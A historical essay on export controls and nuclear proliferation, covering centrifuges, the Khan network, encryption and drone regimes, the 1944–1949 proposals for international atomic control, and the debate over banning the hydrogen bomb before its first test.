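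Export controls barely restrict a centrifuge like this. They cover finished rotor tubes but not the unformed material, which most countries could shape for themselves. They also cover the electrical drives that run centrifuges at high speed, but the British used hi-fi amplifiers instead.

A government could apply wider controls if it knew about the programme, but centrifuge plants give off little that an outsider can detect. The Soviet Union opened its first one in 1957, and the United States learned of it when the Russians disclosed it 34 years later. Kemp concludes that export controls cannot stop a determined state from building basic centrifuges, and that governments should address the reasons states want the bomb.

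Nextgov's *Expert* (2014) reports that he still sees a use for the controls against advanced centrifuges and other routes to the bomb, and against states such as Libya that struggle to run a research programme.

### Whether controls bought years

Kemp starts from countries that acquired centrifuges, so we can't tell from his count how many others gave up because they couldn't buy parts. The programmes were "without foreign help" only in a narrow sense, because they had an American government report to work from. The 25 months cover only the time until a centrifuge was ready for the factory, well before a country would have a bomb.

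The sharpest disagreement is over the states that worried governments most. *Gas Centrifuges and Nuclear Proliferation*, a presentation on illicit trade, holds that Pakistan, Iraq, Iran and North Korea couldn't make centrifuges on their own and had to buy abroad. If that is right, cutting off their purchases should have delayed them considerably. Similarly, would-be nuclear states seldom build their programmes alone, according to a discussion that Carnegie (2010) held with two specialists, Matthew Kroenig and David Albright.

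Kemp replies that Pakistan and Iran had their own programmes before they received help and would almost certainly have succeeded without it. Both sides agree that these states bought abroad. They disagree about whether the states had to or whether buying merely looked easier, which a list of purchases can't show.

Iraq is the best evidence for the opposing view, that countries need foreign help. Its covert 1987 programme floundered until German engineers joined it, according to Physics Today's *The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation*. An old study by the American contractor Union Carbide found that even a fairly undeveloped country could secretly build a centrifuge plant, but would need foreign help to do it quickly, according to the National Security Archive's *Early Atomic Energy Commission Studies Show Concern over Gas Centrifuge Proliferation risk*.

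Most defenders of controls claim only that they delay weapons programmes. Peter Jenkins, a former British ambassador to the IAEA, broadly accepts Kemp's argument but notes that controls make states develop the technology themselves and spend time fixing the faults that result. (Jenkins, in *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation*, counts thirteen unaided countries, not fourteen.) Robichaud, writing in Asterisk, likewise credits the rules adopted after 1974 with making a bomb slower, riskier and more expensive to build. Kemp himself accepts that early detection let governments block some of Pakistan's and Iran's purchases and slow both programmes.

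Nobody knows how long a delay this caused. Pakistan obtained centrifuge designs in 1975 and could make material for about one bomb every two years by around 1983. Eight years is much longer than Kemp's average would suggest, but he attributes this to the difficult design Pakistan chose, and export controls may explain only part of the gap. According to the Foreign Service Journal (2025), the effectiveness of export controls in general has seldom been rigorously evaluated.

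Governments didn't always apply the controls strictly, either. An American audit, GAO (1994), found that between 1988 and 1992 officials had approved a significant number of licences to export dual-use nuclear goods, which have both civilian and weapons uses, to eight countries of concern, including Iraq, Iran and Pakistan. Those years are therefore a poor guide to what tighter controls could have done.

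### The Khan network

Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, evaded the controls first as a buyer and later as a seller. In 1975, while working for a Dutch centrifuge contractor, he stole designs and information about suppliers. Pakistan then knew which European firms made the parts.

When exporters grew wary of selling to Pakistan, Khan bought through front companies in other countries. In a 1999 interview quoted by exportcontrols.info, he said these companies operated in countries including Japan and Singapore and charged a commission of 15 to 25 percent. One effect of the controls was therefore to raise the price Pakistan paid. Iraq got around the controls in 1987 by buying part of a German engineering firm, H+H Metalform, which then supplied its centrifuge programme with equipment and expertise. A German court later convicted senior company officials, according to exportcontrols.info's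 *Case Studies of Illicit Procurement Networks*.

By then Khan was selling too. Iran became his first major customer in 1987, and Libya and North Korea followed. Libya also received a design for the weapon itself. Iraq turned him down because it suspected a sting.

Kemp doubts that Khan's customers got good value. Khan's drawings were incomplete and described an advanced machine that was very hard to make, so Pakistan and some of his buyers might have done better developing a simple centrifuge of their own. Intelligence agencies were also watching Khan, so dealing with him exposed his customers. Nearly all the American intelligence on Libya's programme concerned its purchases.

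Those agencies finally acted in October 2003, when American and European authorities diverted the *BBC China*, a German-owned ship, to an Italian port and found centrifuge parts bound for Libya. Libya renounced its weapons programme that December and handed over its equipment. In February 2004 Khan confessed on Pakistani television, and Pakistan's president pardoned him. Export controls alone had not shut down the business in the roughly sixteen years between the first sale to Iran and the seizure of the ship. Even then the design was still in circulation, as experts quoted in Electricity Forum's *Slender and Elegant, It Fuels the Bomb* warned.

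Kemp concludes from this that, with the black market gone, a future nuclear state may build a simple machine at home, where fewer outsiders will notice.

### Encryption and armed drones

Governments' ability to withhold a technology depends heavily on what it is, as two examples from outside the nuclear field show. The first is encryption software, which scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. American law treated strong encryption as a munition, and for much of the 1990s companies could freely export only versions with short keys, usually 40 bits long. A 40-bit key has about a trillion possible values, few enough that a group of ordinary computers could try them all.

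In 1991 the programmer Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a free program for encrypting e-mail, and copies soon reached other countries. Federal prosecutors investigated him for about three years and then dropped the case. Supporters also printed the program's source code in books, which they could legally export, and volunteers in Europe scanned the pages to recreate the working software.

The controls often left ordinary users abroad with the weakened versions of American products, but they did little to stop anyone who wanted strong encryption. In January 2000 the government lifted most of the restrictions, and later that year it chose a cipher by two Belgian cryptographers as its own new standard. There had never been much of a chokepoint, because encryption needs no scarce material or factory, and foreign mathematicians were as capable as American ones.

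Armed drones need factories. The Missile Technology Control Regime, which seven Western-aligned governments set up in 1987, asks members to refuse almost all exports of missiles and drones that can carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres. The United States refused to sell large armed drones to several friendly governments. China, which isn't a member, sold its own models to some of them, including Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates.

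Turkey is a member of the Missile Technology Control Regime, but it built its own armed drone after the United States declined to sell it any. The drone, the Bayraktar TB2, carries about 150 kilograms, well under the regime's payload limit, and Turkey has exported it widely. In 2020 the United States loosened its interpretation of the regime's rules for slower drones, partly because American firms were losing sales.

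The regime has always had trouble winning over countries outside it. *Limiting the proliferation of WMD means of delivery* (2022) describes a perception that it favours states that have missiles over those that don't. Suppliers outside the group also have little reason to follow its rules and good commercial reasons to ignore them.

### How long a chokepoint lasts

How long a substitute takes to appear depends partly on how many people want it, as well as on how hard it is to find. Armed drones took more than twenty years to spread after 1987, but for much of that time few governments wanted them. Encryption spread almost at once because many people wanted it and could copy it for free.

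Countries sometimes start looking for another route to a weapon before a supplier refuses them. Khan took the centrifuge designs in 1975, two years before France held up the sale of a reprocessing plant to Pakistan under American pressure. The denial didn't give Pakistan the idea of enrichment, but it did make enrichment more important to the country.

Some states look for a substitute but never manage to use it. Libya had foreign designs and parts, and American intelligence failed to detect its programme for about sixteen years, but the programme never succeeded. Kemp blames this mainly on Libya's failure to organise a stable research effort. The rule therefore best fits capable and determined states, which are the ones that most worry the governments imposing the controls.

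Withholding materials or equipment has to begin before the weapon's design circulates and while the suppliers can still act together. The Americans met neither condition with the centrifuge in 1960, because Zippe's reports were public and European laboratories had their own programmes. The same two conditions apply to a government that tries to withhold AI chips.

In eight decades nobody has found a substitute for fissile material in a nuclear weapon. But states found other ores and cheaper ways to enrich uranium, so controls on one source or one method became less effective. Terrorists would probably still need a state's fissile material, because Kemp estimates that even a simple centrifuge programme, which a small engineering firm could manage, may be beyond a loosely organised group.

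## Proposals for international control while one state held the bomb, 1944–1949

Groves wanted the United States and Britain to control the world's uranium. More than a year before Hiroshima, others in and around the Manhattan Project began proposing that an international body control it instead. Their plans would have bound the United States as well as its rivals, so they were fairer than an ore monopoly but much harder to agree on.

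### Bohr and the case for telling Stalin early

Niels Bohr escaped from occupied Denmark in 1943 and became an adviser to the Manhattan Project. He expected an arms race after the war and thought the best time to prevent it was while the Soviet Union was still an ally and nobody had a bomb. He wanted the United States to tell Stalin about the project and open talks on controlling the bomb. He proposed this to Winston Churchill in May 1944 and to Franklin Roosevelt in August.

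In a memorandum for Roosevelt that July, Bohr asked for a complete exchange of scientific information, some guarantee of common security, and cooperation among scientists. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021), which studies these years for lessons about AI, points out that he gave no specifics. He didn't discuss stages, inspection, raw materials or what would happen to existing plants.

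Bohr's meeting with Churchill went badly. Roosevelt was friendly, and Bohr left thinking he had made progress, but Roosevelt seldom disagreed with people to their faces. In September Roosevelt and Churchill met at Roosevelt's home in Hyde Park and rejected the idea of telling the world about the bomb. They also ordered inquiries to make sure Bohr leaked nothing to the Russians.

Two senior officials, Vannevar Bush and his colleague James Conant, shared some of Bohr's reasoning. That same month they told Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, that other countries could catch up within four years and that the United States could not monopolise raw materials indefinitely. They suggested sharing the science with all countries, keeping only manufacturing and military details secret, and having an international organisation carry out inspections. Bush recorded in his *Memorandum to Dr. Conant* that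 he had told Stimson full scientific exchange would make a secret race much less likely.

### The Franck Report

In June 1945 seven scientists at the Manhattan Project's Chicago laboratory sent the War Department a report on what the bomb would do to world politics. The physicist James Franck led the group, and Szilard was a member. They argued that the United States would lose the trust it needed for an agreement on international control if it used the bomb in a surprise attack on a Japanese city. They proposed setting off the first bomb in a desert or on a barren island, in front of observers from many countries.

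Franck's group had thought about control in more detail than Bohr had. They suggested rationing uranium ore or tracking every pound of uranium mined, and they didn't think a written promise alone would be enough. They expected the arms race to start no later than the morning after the first demonstration, and they thought other countries would need three or four years to overcome the American head start. They wrote that if an agreement looked unlikely, even a demonstration might be a mistake, because the United States would do better to keep the bomb secret as long as it could.

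Oppenheimer, Fermi and two other scientists advising the government replied within days that they could think of no demonstration likely to end the war. At the Potsdam conference in July, Truman told Stalin only that the United States had a new weapon of unusual force. Stalin already knew about the project from his spies.

### Stimson's direct approach

Stimson changed his mind several times. In a paper he gave Truman in July 1945, he still wanted to withhold information and delay Soviet participation until Russia became freer at home. By September he had decided that demanding this would only cause resentment. His *Memorandum by the Secretary of War (Stimson) to President Truman* (1945) proposed talking to the British and then approaching Moscow directly.

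Under Stimson's plan, the United States would stop making and improving bombs if Britain and the Soviet Union agreed not to build them. It would lock away its existing bombs if all three governments promised never to use one without the others' consent. The three might also share the commercial benefits of atomic energy. He wanted to leave smaller countries out at first because he doubted that Stalin would take seriously a conference that included them.

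He guessed that the Soviet Union would need four to twenty years to make a bomb, but he thought the exact date mattered less than whether the Soviet government would by then be a willing partner. He warned that if Washington kept negotiating with "this weapon rather ostentatiously on our hip", the Russians would become more suspicious and work harder on their own bomb. He admitted that his approach was a gamble on Soviet good faith and might let them build a bomb a little sooner.

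The cabinet discussed the idea on 21 September, as Stimson was retiring. Some of those present thought he wanted to hand over the bomb. Patterson, his successor, supported the plan in *Proposed Action for Control of Atomic Bombs*. The plan included no inspection and no penalties, so Stalin could have signed it and carried on working on a bomb in secret, and the Americans would have had little chance of finding out.

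Truman instead turned first to Britain and Canada. In November the three governments declared that no country could keep a monopoly of the bomb and that the United Nations should set up a commission on control. In December James Byrnes, the Secretary of State, took a plan to Moscow. It drew on Bush's proposal to begin with open science, move on to inspection and end with the United States converting its bombs to peaceful uses. Stalin agreed to the commission, which opened the kind of international debate that Stimson had advised against.

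### The Atomic Development Authority

Byrnes then asked a committee under Dean Acheson, his deputy, to work out an American position. A board of five consultants did most of the work in about seven weeks. Its chairman was David Lilienthal, who ran the Tennessee Valley Authority, a government power company. Oppenheimer was the only nuclear physicist, and the other three members were business executives.

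In *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, usually known as the Acheson–Lilienthal Report, Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946) concluded unanimously that outlawing the bomb and sending inspectors to check would fail, though they had started from the common view that governments should do this. Their main reason was rivalry between governments. Most of the work needed for a power station is also needed for a bomb, so any country with its own uranium mines, enrichment plants and reactors would be partway to a bomb, and its rivals would fear that it meant to go further. A government that suspected its neighbour of secretly building a bomb would have a reason to start its own, and constant checks on everyone's honesty would feed the suspicion.

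Inspection would also be hard to carry out. The inspectors would have to watch every step from ore to weapon, because no single checkpoint was reliable enough. The consultants cited an estimate that just one gaseous diffusion plant for enriching uranium would need 300 inspectors. They would have to keep track of scientists, and probably students, as well as meters and accounts. The consultants doubted that good scientists would take such dreary work. Without them, the inspectors would fall behind and could hardly search for a factory that used a process they had never heard of.

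The consultants therefore proposed assigning all the dangerous work to an Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations instead of national governments. The Authority would own or lease every useful deposit of uranium and thorium, and run the mines, the enrichment plants and the reactors that made plutonium. It would also survey the world for new deposits and look for ways to recover uranium from poor ore. National governments and companies could still do research and run power stations, under licence and with fuel that the Authority supplied.

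This would make the inspectors' job much simpler, because any enrichment plant outside the Authority's control would be a violation, whatever its owner said it was for. The Authority would also carry out its own research, including on explosives, so that it knew at least as much as anyone trying to evade it.

The consultants also planned for the system's collapse. They wanted the Authority to spread its plants among several countries so that, if governments seized the plants on their soil, none would start far ahead of the others. A seizure would also be a clear warning to other countries. The plan was meant to ensure that others would notice in time if a government tried to get a bomb, though it wouldn't have made getting one impossible.

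The consultants thought the Authority could safely hand out fuel that it had "denatured", meaning mixed with another isotope that would spoil it for a bomb and could not be removed chemically. Scientists questioned this almost at once, and within two weeks of the report's publication Groves had called a group of experts together to discuss it, according to the State Department press notice *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (1946). Denaturing turned out to give less protection than the consultants expected. Uranium diluted with uranium-238 must be enriched again before it can fuel a bomb, but the centrifuge later made that step cheaper. Plutonium from ordinary reactor fuel can still be used in a bomb.

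The other assumption was that useful uranium was scarce. Summerscales (2026), in *The Race to Nonproliferation*, a history from the Los Alamos laboratory, reports that by the 1950s uranium had proved too common for control of the mines to work. Even a successful agreement would therefore have had to rely more and more on finding secret plants, which the consultants had tried to keep to a minimum.

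The Acheson–Lilienthal report said little about the move from an American monopoly to international control. The United States would release its knowledge in stages, with the design of the bomb last. Acheson's committee, which included Bush, Conant and Groves, estimated that the first stage might shorten a capable country's five-year bomb programme by up to a year. The plan set no date for the United States to stop making bombs.

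### What Baruch changed

Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old financier, to present the American proposal, largely because Congress trusted him. Baruch refused to be a "messenger boy" for somebody else's report. On 14 June 1946 he told the UN commission that any violator must face "immediate, swift, and sure punishment", and that no country should be able to veto that punishment.

Any of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council, including the Soviet Union, could veto its decisions. Acheson's group had deliberately avoided discussing enforcement and the veto, according to *The Manhattan Project*, an official history. Acheson and the columnist Walter Lippmann thought Baruch was wrong to insist on removing the veto, because his demand made agreement harder and the change would have mattered little in a crisis. If a great power broke the treaty and began making bombs, the only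 serious response would be a threat of war, which other countries could make whatever happened in the Security Council.

He also wanted private industry to do the mining and refining. As a first step, he asked for a survey of Soviet uranium. The United States would give up its bombs only at the end. The Carnegie Endowment (2005) describes this as a guarantee to eliminate the whole stockpile once the Authority could ensure that no other country was able to build a bomb.

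The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, replied five days later with a plan that reversed the order.

| | Acheson–Lilienthal Report | Baruch Plan | Soviet plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mines and refineries | The Authority owns or leases them | Private firms run them under the Authority's supervision | Stay in national hands |
| Enrichment and plutonium production | The Authority | The Authority | Stay in national hands |
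| Punishment for violations | Left open | Swift, with no veto | Under each country's own laws; the veto stays |
| American bombs | Given up at a late stage, with no date | Given up once control works | Destroyed within three months of the treaty taking effect |

Neither government could accept the order of steps the other proposed. The Soviet plan would have required the Americans to destroy their bombs before anyone had checked whether the Soviet Union was building its own. Baruch's plan would have required the Soviet government to reveal its uranium deposits while American factories went on making bombs. *Pravda*, the Communist Party newspaper, made that complaint in its first detailed attack on the plan. Truman's Secretary of Commerce, Henry Wallace, made it too. He told Truman that the Russians had only two cards, American ignorance of their research and of their ore, and that the United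 States wanted to see both before deciding whether to play.

The Soviet Union softened its stated position a little that autumn. In October, Dmitrii Skobel'tsyn, a physicist advising the Soviet delegation, warned Moscow that the Soviet Union appeared to oppose all verification. Vyacheslav Molotov, the foreign minister, then suggested that the Soviet proposals call for permanent international control with special inspection bodies, and Stalin approved. But these bodies were to be part of the Security Council system, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

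On 31 December 1946 the commission approved a report containing Baruch's proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The official Soviet reason for abstaining, according to OSTI's *international control*, was that the plan did not prohibit the bomb. The Soviet Union could still block the plan in the Security Council. According to *The Baruch Plan* (Wu, 1972), a study for Congress, the commission resumed work in 1947, reported a stalemate in May 1948, and suspended its talks in November 1949.

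### The Soviet timetable

By the time Baruch spoke, the Soviet crash programme was ten months old.

| Date | Proposals and talks | Soviet programme |
|---|---|---|
| 1943 | | Kurchatov sets up a small laboratory in Moscow |
| May–September 1944 | Bohr sees Churchill and Roosevelt, who turn him down | Kurchatov complains that the project lacks support |
| June 1945 | Franck Report | |
| August 1945 | | Two weeks after Hiroshima, Stalin orders a crash programme under his security chief, Lavrentii Beria |
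| September 1945 | Stimson's memorandum | |
| January 1946 | The United Nations sets up its commission | Stalin tells Kurchatov not to look for cheap methods |
| March–June 1946 | Acheson–Lilienthal Report, Baruch Plan and Soviet reply | |
| December 1946 | The commission votes on the 31st | The first Soviet reactor starts up on the 25th |
| May–June 1948 | The commission reports a stalemate | The first large plutonium reactor starts up |
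| August 1949 | | First test |
| November 1949 | The talks end | |

The negotiations did not slow either country's programme. The American stockpile grew from about seven bombs in January 1946 to 50 by the end of 1948. Soviet scientists started their first reactor six days before the commission voted on Baruch's report. This experimental reactor made very little plutonium, but it showed that they could build larger ones.

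### Was there a missed chance?

Historians who believe that the United States missed a chance mostly place it before Hiroshima. Martin Sherwin argued in *A World Destroyed* (1975) that Roosevelt had a real choice in 1944 and decided to keep the bomb as an Anglo-American advantage in dealing with Stalin after the war. In his view, secrecy about the bomb was itself a policy towards the Soviet Union, and Truman inherited it. Barton Bernstein similarly stressed in *Roosevelt, Truman, and the Atomic Bomb* (1975) that Roosevelt directed the secrecy at Russia as well as Germany.

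Bernstein was less hopeful about the later talks. In a 1974 article he concluded that neither government had been willing to take the risks that the other required. McGeorge Bundy, who had helped Stimson write his memoirs and later served as President Kennedy's national security adviser, doubted that Stalin would have accepted an agreement. But he criticised Washington for never testing Stalin with a serious private approach.

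The opposing historians believe that Stalin would have built the bomb whatever Washington offered. David Holloway, who wrote the standard history of the Soviet programme, examines Stalin's cables from late 1946 in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* (2020). The cables show that Stalin and Molotov paid close attention to the wording of their proposals, but Holloway does not infer from this that they thought an agreement possible or even desirable. Stalin had already started a crash programme to build the bomb and wanted to deny the United States any political gain from its monopoly, so it made sense to criticise Baruch's plan while offering a reasonable-sounding alternative.

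Campbell Craig and Sergey Radchenko similarly argue in *The Atomic Bomb and the Origins of the Cold War* (2008) that Stalin saw scientific exchange mainly as a way to get American knowledge, and that he expected either to catch up or to offset the American bomb with larger conventional forces. Beria's report to Stalin on a visit to Bohr, published in the Wilson Center's *Cold War International History Project Bulletin* (1994), supports the first point. In late 1945 Soviet intelligence sent a physicist to Copenhagen with a list of technical questions for Bohr. He appears to have revealed little that wasn't in the Smyth Report, but the Soviet government had treated the best-known advocate of openness as a possible source of secrets.

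Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given up building a bomb, and that Stalin knew Truman wouldn't give up his. Gromyko had presented the Soviet plan, but he was judging in old age what someone else would have done. Stalin's order to Kurchatov in January 1946 is better evidence. Before seeing either the Acheson–Lilienthal Report or the Baruch Plan, Stalin told him to work on a grand scale and not worry about the cost. That makes it hard to blame Baruch's changes for the outcome. A more generous American plan might have embarrassed the Soviet delegation, but there is no sign that it would have stopped the Soviet bomb programme.

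The Soviet evidence is less decisive about 1944. Kurchatov's complaints show that Stalin's government did not yet give the bomb much priority, so there was less to stop. But it had started the project because of intelligence about British and American work, and it already knew its allies were hiding something. Holloway doubts that an early disclosure would have changed Stalin's mind. However, nobody made Stalin an offer in 1944, so his archives can't show how he would have answered.

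Bohr's proposal meets two of the standards for a good counterfactual, because it required only one decision and Roosevelt was actually presented with the choice. A good counterfactual also needs evidence of how others would have responded, and there is little for Stalin. Sherwin's claim that Roosevelt turned down an option is well supported, but there is very little evidence for the further claim that taking it would have prevented or even delayed the Soviet bomb.

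The Soviet timetable better supports another idea from 1945, the warning by Franck's group that the race would begin as soon as the United States revealed the bomb. Stalin began his crash programme two weeks after Hiroshima. If the United States had kept the bomb hidden, as the group suggested it might if agreement looked unlikely, the Soviet project would probably have stayed small for longer. The gain might have been modest, though, because Soviet spies had already reported on the design and the planned test. Any American president would also have found it hard to explain spending two billion dollars on a weapon and then not using it.

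### Support in Washington and terms Moscow could accept

For a few months in 1946, official American policy was that an international body should own uranium deposits and run atomic plants in every country. Zaidi and Dafoe find this remarkable, since the UN charter allowed nothing so intrusive and no other weapon of the period prompted a similar plan. They attribute it to the shock of the bomb and the war just ended, which made people willing to consider ideas that would normally have sounded extreme. The campaign by the atomic scientists, who had suddenly become famous, also helped.

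Much of this support was weak. Truman lost interest by mid-1946, as he became convinced that concessions would not restrain Soviet foreign policy. News in February of Soviet atomic spying had already damaged support for international control. Baruch and his advisers regarded their plan as the most the United States could safely offer, and they preferred no agreement to a weaker one because they thought the country would stay ahead for decades without one. Oppenheimer later described the plan as "a negotiating position, not a basis for agreement" (quoted in Summerscales). By 1947 he was urging the American delegate to withdraw from the talks.

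American officials' confidence in a long monopoly rested on poor information. Groves forecast that it would last twenty years, and few officials could challenge him because he controlled most of the secret facts. In January 1946 a group of military planners assumed that the air force had 196 atomic bombs, when the United States had about seven. Truman was visibly shocked when Lilienthal told him the true number in 1947. Officials who expected a long monopoly with a large arsenal had little reason to trade it away. Some Americans were calling for war while the monopoly lasted.

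Better information would not have removed the main obstacle, which was that inspectors with enough access to reassure Washington would also have learned where the Soviet plants were, and so where to bomb them. Stalin firmly opposed admitting foreign inspectors in any case. Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that any monitoring could have satisfied both governments, and think the talks would have failed for several independent reasons. They think success would have required very different circumstances, such as a Soviet Union willing to accept a junior role, or two countries of roughly equal strength. They also caution that this is a single case and that historians know much more about the American side than the Soviet one.

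The shock therefore made a radical plan respectable in Washington but did not change the minimum terms either government would accept. The explosion persuaded many Americans to support international control, but it also persuaded Stalin to build a bomb as fast as he could. An agreement would have had less to undo in 1944, when the Soviet project was still small, but few people outside the Manhattan Project knew then that a bomb was being developed.

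## Banning a weapon before it is tested or deployed

The Soviet test of August 1949 ended most of the remaining hope for international control, but it also led the US government to consider the hydrogen bomb, then known as the Super, which existed only in theory. The American and Soviet governments could have given it up without destroying anything they owned, which had not been true of the atomic bomb since 1945.

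American physicists had studied the idea of a hydrogen bomb for seven years at low priority. After the Soviet atomic test, Lewis Strauss, one of the five members of the Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the American nuclear programme, wanted an effort as large, if necessary, as the one that had built the atomic bomb. Edward Teller, two other prominent physicists and Senator Brien McMahon supported him, and the Commission consulted its scientific advisers at Strauss's request.

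### What the advisers recommended

The advisers met on 29 and 30 October 1949 under Robert Oppenheimer. The report of the General Advisory Committee (1949) explains that a fission bomb would have to ignite deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, probably with the help of tritium, a heavier form that ignites more easily. Deuterium is cheap, and adding more of it makes a larger explosion, so the only limit on the bomb's power would be what an aircraft or ship could carry. The committee expected an explosion hundreds of times larger than that of existing bombs. It thought a determined effort had a better than even chance of success within five years.

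It also pointed out that only a full test could show whether a design worked, and that getting one to work might take many tests. This technical point later became the basis of the case for a test ban.

None of the eight members present would endorse a high-priority programme, but they weren't opposed to nuclear weapons in general. In the same report, they asked for more fissile material, more bombs for battlefield use and continued work on "boosting", which uses a little fusion fuel to make a fission bomb more efficient.

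The members disagreed about what the United States should promise. Six of them, including Oppenheimer and James Conant, wanted an unconditional commitment never to build the Super, which they thought might become a weapon of genocide. They argued that the large American stock of atomic bombs would be an adequate reply if the Soviet Union built and used a Super anyway. They hoped American restraint would set an example.

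The other two, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, used stronger moral language, calling the Super "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light", but proposed something closer to a bargain. They wanted the president to invite other countries to join a pledge not to develop it. They thought it highly probable that the United States could detect another country's test without inspectors. The main report says some members wanted the American commitment to depend on the Soviet response, which can only mean Fermi and Rabi.

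### The choice Truman was offered

Three of the five commissioners opposed the programme. Truman then asked for advice from Dean Acheson, by now Secretary of State; Louis Johnson, the Secretary of Defense; and David Lilienthal, the Commission's chairman. McGeorge Bundy reconstructed what followed in a 1982 essay for The New York Review of Books.

Acheson talked to Oppenheimer and Conant but could not see why American restraint should lead to Soviet restraint. Bundy adds that neither scientist ever gave a solid reason to expect that it would. The military chiefs told Truman that it would be intolerable for the Soviet Union alone to have the hydrogen bomb, and that an American decision not to build it would not stop anyone else. By 19 January 1950 Truman thought their position made good sense.

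The final meeting, on 31 January, lasted seven minutes. Truman asked whether the Russians could do it, everyone nodded, and he said that in that case there was no choice. He announced the decision the same day and secretly ordered an all-out effort in March.

Bundy thinks that, given a choice between building the bomb and giving it up alone, Truman was right to build it. But nobody showed him a third possibility, an agreement along the lines Fermi and Rabi had suggested. There is no record that anyone even asked the two physicists to explain their idea further.

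Secrecy was partly to blame. George Kennan, who headed the State Department's policy planning staff, advised Acheson on the Super without knowing how many atomic bombs the United States had. The officials who did the staff work kept to their own agencies' agendas. Truman also wanted to decide before the newspapers took up the subject.

The failure of the Baruch Plan also made a simpler agreement harder to propose, even though such an agreement would have avoided the demand that Stalin had found hardest to accept. Acheson, Lilienthal and Oppenheimer had learned from the failure that it was politically dangerous to seem soft on inspection. Oppenheimer warned Kennan that autumn that any plan less binding than the existing American one would cause too much argument to win approval in time.

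### How a test ban could have been checked from afar

Under the ban that Bundy describes, neither government would set off a fusion explosion large enough to send debris into the international atmosphere. Each could continue theoretical work, which the other could not monitor anyway.

The means of checking a ban on hydrogen bomb tests already existed. In September 1949 an American weather aircraft flying between Japan and Alaska collected radioactive dust from the first Soviet atomic test, and chemists worked out from the dust what had exploded. A hydrogen bomb would produce far more debris, with a different mixture of isotopes. A rival would need to watch only for a test, which no builder could skip and which could be detected from thousands of kilometres away, whereas the 1946 plans had to cover every step from ore to weapon.

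The ban would still have been awkward to draft. The United States planned to test a boosted fission bomb, which uses a small amount of fusion, in 1951, and the Soviet bomb of August 1953 relied only partly on fusion. Negotiators would have had to decide which of these to allow, perhaps by limiting the size of the explosion.

A government could also have prepared in secret under the ban and tested only when it was ready. But the test would have warned the other country before the first hydrogen bombs entered the stockpile. The device that American officials were about to test in 1952 weighed around 80 tons and was useless for war, and they expected the first bombs to be in the stockpile about eighteen months after a successful test. The other country would have had those months to respond, and a large stock of atomic bombs to rely on meanwhile.

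### Bush's appeal before the first test

In 1951 Teller and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam found a design in which a small fission explosion could ignite a fusion explosion of almost any size. The government planned to test it on 1 November 1952.

That spring the State Department had gathered a panel of outside consultants on disarmament. The department's *Minutes of Meeting With the Panel of Consultants on Disarmament* (1952) list Oppenheimer, Vannevar Bush and Allen Dulles of the Central Intelligence Agency among the members. Its *Memorandum for the Files* records that the members met privately on 6 May, chose Oppenheimer as chairman and agreed to ask for Bundy as secretary. Bundy was therefore writing in 1982 about people he had worked with, although he criticises Oppenheimer quite sharply.

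Bush saw that a test ban could prevent the weapon only if it came before the first test. He made this argument privately to Acheson, who would not try to change a plan with so much technical success and political support behind it. Nobody put the idea to Truman. When someone suggested, for other reasons, delaying the test until after the presidential election, Truman thought this would let politics interfere with national security. The test went ahead three days before the vote, and the explosion was equivalent to ten million tons of TNT.

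In 1954 Bush told the hearing on Oppenheimer's security clearance that he had thought a ban on tests was the only kind of agreement possible with Russia. He said it would have policed itself, because everyone would have known at once about a violation. Barton Bernstein examined whether this was a missed opportunity in his 1989 article "Crossing the Rubicon".

The 1952 proposal is a better counterfactual than the one for 1949 in one respect, because a senior official heard it and turned it down. But it came at a worse time. In 1949 nobody knew whether the Super would work, so the United States might have lost nothing by giving it up. By 1952 the Americans were fairly confident of their design and believed they were ahead.

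### Would restraint have been safe?

Herbert York, a physicist who had directed the second American weapons laboratory, tried to calculate the risk in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* (1975). He worked out two versions of what might have happened if the United States had followed its advisers in 1950 and the Soviet Union had gone ahead anyway. "Superbomb" here means a weapon of the Teller–Ulam kind, with no practical limit on its size.

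| | What happened | Most probable alternative | Worst plausible alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| First Soviet bomb using some fusion | August 1953 | August 1953 | August 1953 |
| First American superbomb test | November 1952 | September 1955 to April 1956 | September 1955 to April 1956 |
| First Soviet superbomb test | November 1955 | 1957 or 1958 | November 1955 |

York thought the Soviet bomb of 1953 would not have upset the balance, because the United States had tested a pure fission bomb of about the same power in November 1952. The United States would have responded to the 1953 explosion with a crash programme, using better computers than those available in 1950 and data from the boosting tests. Even in the worst case, both countries would have tested a superbomb at about the same time. Going from a test to a large stockpile takes years, and the United States had more factories.

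*Sakharov's H-bomb (1990)*, an article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, supports York's chronology. The Soviet Union tested a design comparable to the American one three years after the American test, so Truman's margin was wider than Strauss supposed. Strauss believed Truman had decided only just in time because an earlier Soviet test, in August 1953, came nine months after the American one, but its design was not comparable.

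York's "most probable" version depends on the shakier assumption that the Soviet Union would have been slower without the American test. He argued that the test showed Soviet physicists a better design was possible, and that its fallout may have given them clues. Yuli Khariton, the chief Soviet weapons designer, later denied that his laboratories learned anything useful from the fallout. Scientific American's *The Riddle of the Third Idea* treats the speed of the Soviet success as an unsolved puzzle with only circumstantial evidence. York's worst case doesn't depend on this assumption, and it matters more for judging safety.

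Bundy accepts York's technical argument but disagrees about the politics. He says that any president who had given up the weapon would have suffered severe political damage if the Soviet Union had then appeared to pull ahead. This is a strong objection to Oppenheimer and Conant's proposal, but a weaker one to a mutual ban. Under a ban, a Soviet test would have broken a promise to the whole world, and the president could have started an American programme with wide support.

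York put the chance of restraint leading to an agreement at much less than even. He thought a delay might have left the question to Eisenhower and Khrushchev, who were more interested in limiting arms than Truman and Stalin were, and that the possible benefit was large enough to justify a small risk.

### How Stalin might have answered

Andrei Sakharov, whose ideas led to the first Soviet hydrogen bombs, wrote in his memoirs that nothing could have persuaded Stalin and Beria to stop developing them. He thought they would have seen American restraint as either a trick or a sign of stupidity and weakness, and would have pressed on either way.

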